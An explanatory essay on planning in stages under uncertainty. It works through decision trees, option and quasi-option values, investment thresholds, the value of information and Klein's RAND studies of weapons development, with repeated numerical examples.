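# Planning in stages under uncertainty: staged investment, prototyping and hedging

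## Decisions made in stages under uncertainty

Planning in stages under uncertainty means dividing a large decision into steps, so that what a planner learns after one step can change the next. For example, a chemical company may open a small plant and enlarge it only if the product sells. The methods grew out of mathematics, economics and business practice in the middle of the twentieth century, and they are now relevant to how fast companies should develop and release AI systems. Planners rely mainly on three strategies. Staged investment means paying for a project in instalments, with a decision to continue or stop before each one. Prototyping means building a limited version, mainly to learn something before committing fully. Hedging means taking an action now that brings a gain, or limits the loss, if the main plan does badly.

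The order of steps matters most when one of them is irreversible, meaning that it cannot be undone, or only at a cost high enough to affect the decision. Traeger (2014) gives global warming, altered ecosystems and sunk investments (money that cannot be recovered) as examples in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. In its discussion of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD says the usual rule needs reformulating when irreversibility and uncertainty come together with an opportunity to learn more. Irreversibility alone is not enough to change how one should decide, because if no new information will ever arrive, a planner who waits faces the same gamble later.

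### Drawing the tree and solving it backward

A decision tree is a diagram of such a problem, read from left to right. Magee (1964) introduced it to managers in *Decision Trees for Decision-Making* with the example of a host who has invited 75 people for cocktails and sees that the sky is overcast. The host must choose between the garden and the house before knowing whether it will rain. Magee drew choices as squares and chance events as circles. Each path through the tree ends in a payoff.

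Comparing the branches takes two calculations, expected value and discounting. The expected value of a chance point is the average of its results, each weighted by its probability. For example, an even chance of 180 or 40 has an expected value of 110. Discounting converts later amounts into their value today. At 10% a year, 110 due in a year is worth 100 now, because 100 invested today would grow to 110. A project's net present value is its expected benefits minus its expected costs, all discounted to today.

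Suppose a project has a nonrefundable cost of 100 and returns either 180 or 40, with equal probability, as soon as the investor pays. The investor can pay now, or wait one period, learn which return the project would bring, and then decide whether to invest. Money paid or received one period from now is worth 0.9 of its face value today.

Investing now has a net present value of 0.5 × 180 + 0.5 × 40 − 100 = 10. Because this is positive, the project passes the usual test.

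The value of waiting can be found by backward induction, which means finding the best last choice first and working back to the present. If the investor waits and learns that the return is 180, investing yields 80 and declining yields 0, so the investor invests. If the return is 40, investing loses 60, so the investor declines and gets 0. The values 80 and 0 then replace the two choices on the tree. Their average is 40, and discounting by one period gives 0.9 × 0.5 × 80 = 36. Waiting is therefore worth 36, compared with 10 for investing now and 0 for walking away, so the investor should wait.

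The difference of 26 is a simple case of option value, the extra worth of being able to choose later, and it exists because the investment can't be refunded. If the investor could return a bad project immediately for the full 100, investing now would be worth 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 0 = 40, and there would be no reason to wait. Impatience matters much less in this example. The discount factor would have to fall from 0.9 to below 0.25 before investing now was worth more than waiting.

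The mathematician Richard Bellman gave the method its general form. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, rested it on a "principle of optimality": whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be the best ones for the situation that it produced. In symbols, with N stages left and the system in state p,

f_N(p) = max over k of E[ f_{N−1}(z) ].

Here k runs over the available actions, z is the state that follows, and E is the average over chance outcomes. The best value today comes from the action that leads, on average, to the best position tomorrow. Once f is known for the last stage, the equation gives f for the stage before, and so on back to the first.

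Waiting or starting small is not always the better choice. Magee's main example is an invented company, Stygian Chemical, with a new product that it expects to sell for ten years. A big plant costs $3 million. A small one costs $1.3 million, and the company can expand it after two years for another $2.2 million. The marketing staff put the chance of lasting high demand at 60%, and a strong first two years would raise that estimate to 86%. Magee starts with the later decision and finds that, after a strong start, expanding has an expected value of $2.67 million, which is $160,000 more than leaving the plant alone. Magee then uses that figure to compare the first choices, and the small plant has an expected value of about $2.4 million against $3.6 million for the big one. The company should therefore build the big plant at once. Starting small is worth less because an expanded small plant earns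 $700,000 a year under high demand, compared with $1 million for a big one, and because building and expanding it costs $3.5 million in total, more than the big plant.

Discounting at 10% a year reverses the second decision but not the first. The cost of expansion is due at once, while the income from it arrives over eight years, so the value of expanding falls to $1.37 million, compared with $1.87 million for leaving the plant as it is. The big plant is still the better first choice, but its lead drops from about $1.2 million to $290,000, so a modest change in the estimates could reverse that decision too.

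Backward induction also requires planners to forecast their own behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* illustrates this with Ulysses, who must sail past the sirens. A naive Ulysses picks the most attractive path on the tree, which is to sail by unbound, hear the song and go home. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts that once he hears the song he will want to stay on the island for ever, so he has the crew tie him to the mast. Some philosophers defend a "resolute" chooser, who sticks to the original plan whatever he later prefers, but it is doubtful that anyone can count on doing so. The investor above has the same problem. Suppose that by next year the project will have a staff and a champion, and the firm will go ahead even if it learns that the return is 40. Then waiting is worth only 0.9 × 10 = 9, slightly less than investing now.

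### Fixed plans and policies

The investor's best course, "wait, then invest only if the return is 180", is a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to each situation the planner may meet. A fixed plan instead sets every action at the start. Control engineers call a fixed plan "open-loop" and a policy "closed-loop".

A small example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows how much an agent can gain by observing the result of its first move before choosing its second. The agent moves twice, each time up or down. Moving down first guarantees a payoff of 20. Moving up first leads to one of two places with equal probability. In one, moving up again pays 30 and moving down pays nothing, and in the other the payoffs are reversed. If the agent must fix both moves in advance, starting upward pays 15 on average, so its best plan is to move down first and collect 20.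 If it can move up, see where it has landed and then choose, it collects 30 every time.

A policy that responds to the score can turn an underdog into a favourite. Atanasov's *Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a chess match of two games, with sudden death if the score is level. The player can play timidly, which draws 90% of the time and otherwise loses, or boldly, which wins 45% of the time and otherwise loses. Neither style makes the player the favourite in a single game, and the best plan fixed in advance wins the match with a probability of about 0.43. Playing boldly at first and turning timid only when ahead raises that probability to about 0.54. The player wins the first game with probability 0.45, and timid play in the second then secures the match 90% of the time and otherwise leads to sudden death. If the player loses the first game, bold play can still force sudden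 death.

The best policy never does worse than the best fixed plan, since a planner can always ignore what happens and follow the fixed plan. Where nothing is uncertain, the two do equally well, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Dynamic Programming* (2015) notes. However, a good policy can take much more work to find. For a problem with ten states, ten actions and four steps, Atanasov counts 10⁴ fixed plans and 10³¹ policies. Bellman's equation reduces the work by letting the planner solve one stage at a time, but large problems remain hard.

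A common compromise is to make a fixed plan and replace it with a new one at every step, based on what has happened. Atanasov recommends this because it takes less work than computing a full policy and does better than never checking what has happened. It works less well when steps are irreversible, as the 180-or-40 project shows. Among fixed plans, investing now is worth 10, investing next period regardless is worth 9, and never investing is worth 0. A planner who replans every period therefore invests at once and has nothing left to replan. Replanning later helps only if the choice of first step already takes into account what the planner will learn.

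### Three meanings of reducing risk

"Reducing risk" may mean raising the expected result, narrowing the spread of possible results, or making ruin less likely. The same project illustrates all three. Suppose a loss of more than 50 would bankrupt the investor, and a partner is willing to take half of the project.

| Choice | Expected result | Possible results | Gap between them | Chance of bankruptcy |
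|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest 100 now | 10 | +80 or −60 | 140 | 50% |
| Take a half share now | 5 | +40 or −30 | 70 | 0 |
| Wait, then invest only if the return is 180 | 36 | +72 or 0 | 72 | 0 |

Waiting is better than investing 100 now by every measure, so it is easy to confuse the different meanings. The differences matter when waiting is impossible, because taking the half share removes the danger of bankruptcy but also halves the expected gain. Comparing spreads can also be misleading. The half share has a slightly narrower spread than waiting, but it can lose 30, while waiting can lose nothing. Choosing the narrower spread can even guarantee failure. If a firm must repay 20 next year and can choose between a sure 19 and an even chance of 0 or 60, taking the 19 means it will certainly fail.

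Maximizing the expected result conflicts more sharply with avoiding ruin when bets repeat. Haghani and Dewey (2017), in *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, gave 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. They told the players that the coin would land heads 60% of the time and capped winnings at $250. Without the cap, staking everything on heads each time would multiply the expected balance by 1.2 per flip, more than any other stake. After ten flips the expected balance would be about $155, but the player would have only a 0.6% chance of having any money left. Staking a fifth of the balance each time would give an expected $37 after ten flips, with almost no danger of ruin.

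That fifth comes from the Kelly criterion, a formula that maximises the long-run growth rate of a bettor's money. For an even-money bet with a probability p of winning, it sets the stake at 2p − 1 of the balance. A typical player using this formula would still end up with far less than the average. Over 300 uncapped flips, the mean outcome is $3.2 million and the median is $10,504, because a few very large winning runs pull up the mean.

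In the actual game, 28% of the players went bust, and 18 of the 61 staked their whole balance on a single flip. Only 21% reached the maximum. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, a player who steadily staked 10 to 20% of their balance had a 95% chance of reaching it. Staking 40% cut that chance to about 70%. Staking 5% protected the $25 but reduced the chance of reaching the maximum by about as much.

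The appropriate meaning depends partly on who is deciding. Magee observed that shareholders may treat a new plant as one of many ventures, some of which will fail, while a middle manager's job and career may depend on it. The shareholders can reasonably judge the plant by its expected result, but the manager has reason to care more about ruin. They may argue over the same decision tree without noticing that they are judging it by different criteria.

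### When nobody knows the probabilities

The discussion so far has assumed that someone can state the probabilities. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight drew the classic distinction between "risk", which people can measure, and "uncertainty", which they cannot. His chapter "The Meaning of Risk and Uncertainty" explains that a business that knows the odds can pool many ventures and treat the losses as a fixed cost, even if it cannot predict any single result. A business cannot do this with a one-off venture that has no track record, because it doesn't know the odds and has no other ventures to pool it with.

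People treat the two situations differently. *STEER* (2024), a set of tests of economic reasoning, includes a well-known problem about an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black. They would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not black". No single estimate of the number of black balls fits both choices, since the first implies fewer than 30 and the second more than 30. In both cases they prefer the bet with known odds, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion.

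One response is to use a range of probabilities. Suppose the project's chance of returning 180 is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The expected value of investing now is then between −18 and 38. A cautious rule called maxmin expected utility ranks each choice by its lowest expected value. It rejects the project because −18 is less than 0, the value of doing nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the rule arguably much too cautious because it ignores the rest of the range. A variant takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected values. With equal weights, the average is 10, so the variant accepts the project. The weights express a degree of pessimism and cannot be derived from evidence about the project.

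Most of this dispute no longer matters once waiting is an option again. If p is the probability of a return of 180, investing now is worth 140p − 60 and waiting is worth 72p. Waiting is therefore better whenever p is below about 0.88, which includes the whole range from 0.3 to 0.7. An investor who cannot name the probability can still be confident in waiting, provided that the delay will reveal the return and the opportunity will still be there.

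## The value of waiting before an irreversible step

Economists first made the general case for waiting in connection with nature conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in a separate article the same year, studied choices such as whether to develop a wilderness. Because development cannot be undone, only preserving the land keeps both options open. As Fisher and Hanemann (1986) put it in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, a planner who ignores the chance of learning more will always understate the net benefit of preservation. This holds even for a planner who is indifferent to risk and cares only about expected value.

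The argument for delay has four premises: the step is irreversible, information will arrive before the next chance to take it, that information could change the best choice, and delay costs less than the information is worth. The project that costs 100 and will be worth either 180 or 40 shows what happens when each premise fails.

| Change to the project | Invest now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
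| None | 10 | 36 | Wait |
| The investor can get 95 of the 100 back at once | 37.5 | 36 | Invest now |
| No information arrives | 10 | 9 | Invest now |
| The low return is 110 instead of 40 | 45 | 40.5 | Invest now |
| Money one period from now is worth 0.2 of its face value instead of 0.9 | 10 | 8 | Invest now |

Irreversibility is a matter of degree. With an immediate refund of 92, investing now and waiting are equally good, so the investor should wait only if a mistake would cost more than 8. In other cases no refund is possible. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) gives the example of a canal through Everglades National Park, which would do irreparable damage to the ecology. A government that postpones the canal can still decide to build it at any time.

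The premise about information also requires that the news arrive whether or not anyone takes the step. Graham-Tomasi (1993), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that the result is undermined when people can learn only by developing, as when a company has to drill in a wilderness to find out how much oil is there. If the investor could discover the project's return only by building it, waiting would be worth 9, and investing now would be better.

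News has no value to a planner whose decision it could not change. If the low return is 110, the investor will go ahead in either case and gains nothing by finding out first. Graham-Tomasi proves more generally that the prospect of learning favours preservation only if some possible news would lead the planner to develop and other news would not.

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concludes that a firm should invest only when the cost of deferring a project exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. For the 180-or-40 project, delay without any news would cost 1, because the project's value would fall from 10 to 9. The information is worth 27, so the firm should wait. The cost of delay would be higher if a rival might take the opportunity first.

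### Three option values

The figure of 27 is the project's quasi-option value, the part of the value of postponing that comes from expecting to learn. Economists also use two related measures, and the three are easy to confuse. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) separates them by comparing four situations. For this project, committing now is worth 10, never investing is worth 0, postponing without expecting to learn anything is worth 9, and postponing and learning the return is worth 36.

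- **Quasi-option value** is the value of postponing with learning minus the value of postponing without it: 36 − 9 = 27.
- **Simple option value** is the value of postponing without learning minus the value of never investing: 9 − 0 = 9.
- **Dixit-Pindyck option value** is the value of the best choice when the investor can wait and learn, minus the value of the best choice when it is now or never: 36 − 10 = 26. Its name comes from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, whose 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty* treats investment projects like financial options.

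The quasi-option value measures what learning adds if the investor postpones. The Dixit-Pindyck value measures the investor's overall gain from being able to postpone, so it also accounts for what the investor gives up by not investing now. When waiting is the best choice and the project has a positive net present value, as in this example, the Dixit-Pindyck value equals the quasi-option value plus the value of postponing without learning, minus the value of investing now: 27 + 9 − 10 = 26.

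Each measure has its own decision rule. With the quasi-option value, the investor should go ahead now only if the net present value exceeds the sum of the quasi-option and simple option values. Here the net present value is 10 and the sum is 36, so the investor waits. With the Dixit-Pindyck value, the investor waits if that value is positive and otherwise follows the usual net present value test. Traeger considers this rule more straightforward but thinks the first explains more, because it separates the cost of waiting from the gain from learning.

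A positive quasi-option value is not enough to justify delay. If money one period from now were worth only 0.2 of its face value, the quasi-option value would still be positive, at 6, and the simple option value would be 2. Their sum is less than 10, so the investor should go ahead, and the Dixit-Pindyck value is zero. The quasi-option and Dixit-Pindyck values are equal when the project just breaks even. If the high return were 160 instead of 180, the net present value would be 0 and both values would be 27.

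The Dixit-Pindyck option value and the quasi-option value can also differ a good deal. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) compares them using Dixit and Pindyck's example of a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. A widget sells for 200 today. Next year the price will move permanently to either 100 or 300, with equal probability. At 10% interest, building now has a net present value of 600, waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 773, and waiting a year and building without learning the new price is worth 545. The Dixit-Pindyck value is therefore 173 and the quasi-option value 227.

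There is little evidence about how large these values are in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes an estimate for tropical forests in Costa Rica, in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. A survey of 158 people about improving water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, found a much larger value. They implicitly required compensation for giving up another year of learning that was more than 75% of their average willingness to pay for the improvements.

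### How far value must exceed cost

In the examples so far, all the news arrives at once. Usually it arrives continuously, and the investor has to decide how good a project must look before starting it. McDonald and Siegel solved this problem for a project that the investor can start at any time for a fixed cost I, and whose value V changes by random percentages.

The investor picks a threshold C and invests when V first reaches it. A higher threshold brings a larger profit, C − I, but the investor will probably wait longer for it. On average, waiting multiplies the profit by (V/C)^β, where β is a number greater than 1 that depends on interest, growth and volatility. The opportunity is therefore worth

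(C − I) × (V/C)^β,

and the threshold that makes this as large as possible is

C* = β/(β − 1) × I.

Suppose that V and I are both 100 and β is 2. Investing now would bring no profit. Waiting to invest until the value reaches 150 makes the opportunity worth 50 × (100/150)², or about 22. A threshold of 300 gives the same figure, and the best threshold, 200, gives 25. A project that only breaks even today can therefore be worth a quarter of its cost to someone who is free to wait.

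Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve (2003), in *Irreversible Investment in Alternative Projects*, give the formula for β:

β = ½ − μ/σ² + √[(½ − μ/σ²)² + 2r/σ²].

Here r is the interest rate, σ is the volatility (the typical size of a year's percentage change in value), and μ is the expected growth rate of the value. For an investor who is neutral about risk, μ equals the interest rate minus the payout rate, which is the yearly income from a finished project as a share of its value. An investor who waits gives up that income. If the interest and payout rates are both 4%, μ is zero and volatility determines the threshold.

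| Volatility | β | Value needed, as a multiple of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 |

At 20% volatility, an investor who follows the usual rule of investing whenever value exceeds cost would start at half the right threshold, which is twice the cost. The threshold is lower when delay is more costly. Raising the payout rate from 4% to 8% lowers it to about 1.4 times the cost. If the payout rate stays at 4% but there is a 4% chance each year that the project suddenly becomes worthless before the investor has started, the threshold falls to about 1.6 times the cost, with everything else unchanged.

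Some evidence suggests that firms act roughly in this way. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the theory's trigger prices with Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity, and finds that the theory explains the size and timing of the investments well. Copper mining suits the theory because mines are hard to resell and the price of copper is public. The formula is harder to apply to a new technology, which has no price history for estimating volatility.

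### Why only bad news counts

In the version of his paper published in 1983, Bernanke argued that waiting helps investors only by letting them avoid investments they would later regret. According to his "bad news principle", the chance that a project will turn out better than expected gives no reason to wait, because an investor who has already invested will benefit anyway.

In the widget factory example, an investor who waits avoids a loss of 400 if the price falls to 100. If the price rises, that investor builds a year late, losing 200 of income but saving about 145 in interest, so the delay costs about 55. The average advantage of waiting is therefore 0.5 × 400 − 0.5 × 55, or about 173, which is the Dixit-Pindyck value. If the good price were 500 instead of 300, the factory would be worth much more, but the advantage of waiting would still be about 173, because the cost of the delay does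 not depend on how far the price rises. If the bad price were 50 instead of 100, the advantage would grow to about 423.

A larger possible gain can even be a reason to invest sooner. In the 180-or-40 project, waiting avoids an expected loss of 30 but delays an expected gain of 40, which costs 4. If the high return were 280, the delay would cost 9, and the advantage of waiting would fall from 26 to 21. The principle also helps explain why volatility raises McDonald and Siegel's threshold. Higher volatility makes both rises and falls larger, and it is the larger falls that make early investment more dangerous. Maoz's *More on Bernanke's “Bad News Principle”* shows that changes confined to sufficiently high profits can leave the threshold unchanged.

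The principle is less straightforward when an investor must choose between projects. Décamps and colleagues consider an investor who could build either a cheap gas plant or a larger, more expensive nuclear plant. At some electricity prices the investor should build neither, even though building the gas plant at once would be right if it were the only option. This is because the investor will want the nuclear plant if the price rises, and would then regret having paid for the gas plant. If the price falls, the investor may build the gas plant, because the nuclear plant is now less likely to be worth building soon. Since either a rise or a fall in price can lead the investor to build, the policy can't be described by a single price threshold.

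### When waiting is irreversible too

In Arrow and Fisher's wilderness example, only development is irreversible. Climate policy is harder because both acting and waiting have irreversible consequences. A government cannot recover the money it spends on low-carbon equipment if warming turns out to be mild, but it also cannot undo the warming that happens while it waits. The OECD notes that people often use the unrecoverable spending to argue for postponing action, and that a decision tree must also include the irreversible warming.

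The 180-or-40 project can represent both. Suppose that equipment costing 100 would prevent climate damage of either 180 or 40, with equal probability, and that scientists will know which after one period. If delay did no harm, the government should wait, for the same reason as the investor. Now suppose that, in the severe case, waiting makes an amount L of the damage impossible to prevent. Waiting is then worth

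0.9 × 0.5 × (80 − L).

When L is 40, waiting is worth 18, compared with 10 for acting now. When L is above about 58, the government should act now. When L reaches 80, waiting is worth nothing because late action would prevent no more damage than it costs. The decision therefore depends on how much damage becomes permanent during the delay, not just on the fact that both choices are irreversible.

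Fisher and Hanemann studied pollution control, where failing to act may be the irreversible mistake. Nutrients from sewage can cause heavy algae growth in a lake and reduce the number of trout. Even after the pollution stops, the trout may never recover, because another species has taken their place. Authorities who control the pollution can allow it again if they later learn that the lake was safe, but if they don't control it, they may learn too late that the lake was in danger.

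Fisher and Hanemann therefore compare the value of later information after each possible first step. The prospect of learning strengthens the case for controlling pollution if the information is worth more after control, and weakens it if the information is worth more after doing nothing. This comparison corrects an ordinary cost-benefit analysis but does not replace it. In the climate example, when L is 60, the information is worth 9 to a government that waits and nothing to one that has already spent the money, yet acting now is still better because it is worth 10 and waiting is worth 9.

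### When expecting to learn favours less caution

If a choice is all or nothing, the prospect of better information can only strengthen the case for waiting. It doesn't change the value of committing now, because a planner who has committed can't respond to news, and it can only raise the value of keeping the choice open. However, many decisions are about how much to build, spend or use. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that the prospect of learning more can then favor committing either more or less now.

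Epstein's condition concerns J(x, b), the best expected result from the second period onward, given a first choice x and the planner's beliefs b after the news. The slope of J with respect to x measures the future benefit of choosing slightly more x today. If that slope is a convex function of beliefs (its graph curves upward), better information leads the planner to choose more x or the same amount. If it is concave, better information leads the planner to choose less x or the same amount. If it is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the information.

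Better information makes beliefs more varied without changing their average. Before a forecast, for example, everyone may put the chance of rain at 50%. After a good forecast, they will put it at 10% on some days and 90% on others. This spread raises the average of a convex function of those beliefs and lowers the average of a concave one.

In one of Epstein's examples, a planner decides how much farmland to leave unpaved, and can pave more later but cannot restore any. An extra acre of farmland is worth more than a paved one only if the planner later wants to keep it. This makes the value of an extra acre a convex function of the planner's later beliefs, so a planner who expects better information leaves more farmland unpaved, as Arrow and Fisher's argument would suggest.

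Suppose someone has wealth of 100 to spend over three periods. Money saved in the first period earns nothing, and money saved in the second will either quadruple or shrink to a quarter, with equal probability. Although spending is irreversible, knowing that they will learn the return before the second decision does not always lead the person to save more in the first period. In Epstein's model, the effect depends on how much the person minds uneven or uncertain consumption, which a coefficient α measures.

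| α | First-period saving if nothing more will be known | First-period saving if the return will be known in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 71.1 | 70.3 |

The arrival of better information in the future has two opposite effects on saving today. It encourages saving, because savings are more useful when the person can respond to the news. It also improves the person's prospects, which reduces the need to sacrifice consumption today. When α is above 1, the second effect is stronger, so the person uses up more wealth now.

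Epstein found a similar ambiguity for a firm that must order machines before it knows the price of its product but can wait to hire workers until it knows more. The prospect of better information leads the firm to order fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, and more if they can't.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the exceptions are narrower than they seem, because the firm is still choosing flexibility. When workers are a poor substitute for machines, a firm with more machines can vary its output over a wider range, so a large order is the flexible choice. This is a reasonable defence of the principle, but it means that a planner cannot simply invest less when more information is coming. The planner must first work out which choice leaves more room to respond.

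They accept that the savings example is a real exception. Their simulations separated dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption, and only dislike of uneven consumption could make people save less when they expected to learn. They consider this a special case because cost-benefit analysis normally adds up discounted benefits regardless of how evenly they are spread over time. The exception does not arise for a project assessed that way. It could still matter to a household living on its savings, or to a society deciding how quickly to use up a limited resource.

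## Research as the purchase of information

An investor can get information by waiting for news, but this delays the investment. Companies can also buy information directly, for example through a market survey, a laboratory test or a pilot plant. The value of information is how much the expected result improves when a choice can depend on a new observation. This is the most that anyone should pay for the research.

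### What a test is worth

The expected value of perfect information is what it would be worth to learn the truth before choosing. Lecturers often explain it with a clairvoyant who is never wrong, as van Dorp and Mazzuchi (2006) do in *Value of Information*. Before the consultation, the chance that the clairvoyant will predict an event equals the planner's own probability for that event.

Suppose an investor can ask the clairvoyant about the 180-or-40 project and get an immediate answer. Investing only if the answer is 180 gains 80 half the time, or 40 on average. Investing without asking gains 10 on average, so perfect information is worth 30. The quasi-option value of 27 in the last section is this 30, discounted because the information arrived one period later.

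Real tests are sometimes wrong, and the expected value of imperfect information accounts for this. Suppose a test predicts the return correctly 80% of the time, whichever return the project has. After a favourable result, the chance of a return of 180 is 80%, and investing is worth 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 60 = 52. After an unfavourable result, investing would lose 32 on average, so the investor declines. Each result is equally likely, so the project is worth 26 with the test and 10 without it, which makes the test worth 16.

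| Accuracy of the test | Investing after a favourable result | Investing after an unfavourable result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | −60 | 30 |
| 90% | 66 | −46 | 23 |
| 80% | 52 | −32 | 16 |
| 60% | 24 | −4 | 2 |
| 55% | 17 | 3 | 0 |

The 55% test is slightly more accurate than a coin toss, but it is worth nothing because the investor would go ahead even after an unfavourable result. The test has value only if it is more than about 57% accurate, because only then does an unfavourable result make the expected return on investing negative.

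The value of perfect information also depends on what the investor believed beforehand. If the chance of a return of 180 were 90% instead of 50%, the information would be worth only 6, because the investor would rarely regret going ahead. If the chance were 10%, it would be worth 8. It is worth most, about 34, when the chance is 43% and the project breaks even on average.

### When free information cannot hurt

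None of these tests has a negative value, which is an instance of a general theorem. According to the theorem, taking free information before choosing never lowers a rational decision maker's expected result, and raises it if there is some chance that the information will make the original choice look inferior. Philosophers usually credit the theorem to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967, but Pettigrew (2024) points out in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that the philosopher Janina Hosiasson had proved it in 1931, and that the philosopher Frank Ramsey also knew the result but never published it.

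Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, explain the proof by comparing it to tax policy. Suppose a government wants to maximise total income and can either impose one tax system on the whole country or choose the best system for each state. Choosing state by state cannot produce a lower total, because the government could still choose the same system everywhere. For the decision maker, each possible observation is like a state. In symbols,

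Σ P(e) × max E[a | e] ≥ max Σ P(e) × E[a | e].

Here e runs over the possible observations, P(e) is the probability of e, and E[a | e] is the expected value of action a given observation e. Each maximum is over the available actions. The decision maker chooses after observing on the left side and before observing on the right side.

The theorem is about averages, so true information can still lead to a worse result. In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so the person plans to stay in. If they learn that it is not raining, going out becomes worth 10 on average, so they go. If it is windy, they end up with 6 instead of 8. But finding out whether it is raining still raises the expected result from 8 to about 9.3.

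Good's proof assumes that the information is free in every sense, including time and missed opportunities. It also assumes that the decision maker maximises expected utility and updates beliefs by the standard rules of probability. Finally, gathering the information must not affect the outcomes at stake, and it must show which one of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities is true.

Ahmed and Salow show what can go wrong when the last of these fails. In their example, someone can choose whether to glance at a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions. If they look, they can judge the hand's position only to within one place. They can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it is even. If the hand is at 53, they will think 52, 53 and 54 equally likely, bet on even and lose. If it is at an even position, they will bet on odd and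 lose. They would do better not to look, because looking leads them to make a losing bet wherever the hand is.

Their other counterexample involves people who do not maximise expected utility. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million, but prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Suppose a draw from 100 numbers settles each gamble, and someone with these preferences can first find out whether the number is one of the 11 for which the options differ. If it is, both problems become a choice between a sure $1 million and a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Whichever option they then prefer conflicts with their original choice in one of the problems, which gives them a reason to avoid finding out in that problem.

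These exceptions are narrow. In practice, the assumption that information is free is the most likely to fail. The theorem also covers only a single decision maker, since information can do harm in games where rivals react to it.

The mathematician David Blackwell extended the result to comparisons between tests. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one experiment more informative than another if it allows results at least as good in every decision problem. He showed that the first experiment is more informative whenever adding random noise to it can reproduce the second. For example, randomly reversing a quarter of the results of an 80% test turns it into a 65% test, so no decision maker should prefer the 65% test at the same price. The 1951 paper proved the converse only for two possible states of the world. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953)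 gave a new proof of the general equivalence and extended it to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

Many tests cannot be ranked this way. Suppose a strict test rejects every bad project but half of the good ones too, while a lenient test passes every good project and half of the bad ones. For the 180-or-40 project, the strict test is worth 10 and the lenient one 15. If the low return were 0 instead of 40, the strict test would be worth 20 and the lenient one would still be worth 15. Which test is better therefore depends on how costly each kind of mistake would be.

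### How early the learning must come

A company developing a new technology can rarely buy one decisive test at the start. It learns whether the project is good mostly by doing the work, so it matters how much it has spent by the time it finds out. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, illustrated this with a system that costs $100 million to develop. If the developer can improve its first estimates only by spending the whole $100 million, it has to decide using those estimates, however poor they are. If $15 or $20 million would remove much of the uncertainty, it should start by looking for cheap ways to rule out bad designs, which Klein compared to solving a crime by eliminating suspects.

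The same condition applies to the 180-or-40 project if the investor can learn the return only by building. Suppose the investor can stop at any time, losing the money already spent, and the work takes so little time that discounting does not matter.

If the return becomes clear after the first 20 is spent, the investor still has 80 to pay. The investor would pay that for a return of 180 but not for a return of 40, so starting the project is worth 0.5 × (180 − 80) − 20 = 30. If the return becomes clear after 50 is spent, starting is worth 15. If it becomes clear only after 60 or more, finishing costs at most 40, so the investor would complete even the bad project. The information is then worth nothing, and starting is worth the same 10 as before. Research of this kind is worthwhile only if it resolves much of the uncertainty before most of the money is spent.

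Klein worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and drew on about fifty case studies, mostly of military projects. The studies show how little developers knew at the start. Of six fighter aircraft, four ended up with different engines than planned, and three with different electronics. Five needed extensive changes to the airframe, and three ended up in quite different military roles. Only one had both the technology and the role its planners intended. In a wider group of 24 weapon projects, only three kept their first choice of engine.

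Klein also found that developers could often learn a lot cheaply. Developing a jet engine could cost more than $150 million, but a preliminary model costing $5 to $15 million gave a much better forecast of its performance than a design study. By the time developers had spent a third to a half of the total, they could usually tell which engines would be good. In eight missile programmes, errors in the predicted completion date fell fairly steadily as work went on, though in one programme the forecasts at first got worse. Preliminary data on 22 weapon systems showed a similar improvement in cost estimates over time. Because the early stages were cheaper than the later ones, Klein expected the improvement to look faster if measured against money spent instead of time.

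This is reasonable evidence that developers could learn early, but weaker evidence that using what they learned made projects succeed. Klein thought the most successful developers began with a loose definition of the system and tested hardware early. His impression came from case studies, which did not separate the effect of early testing from the skill of the firms that chose it.

The economist Frederic Scherer, who had studied weapons programmes at Harvard, disagreed in a comment published with the paper. He guessed that unforeseeable and unavoidable technical problems caused less than 30% of the delays and cost overruns. Other causes, he said, included optimistic estimates meant to sell a programme and deliberate changes of plan. He also objected that although one fighter had four different engines during its development, its planners had known from the beginning that they might use any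 of them. Klein replied that what seems foreseeable in hindsight may not help someone who has to decide beforehand, and that even expert committees could not tell which estimates were badly wrong.

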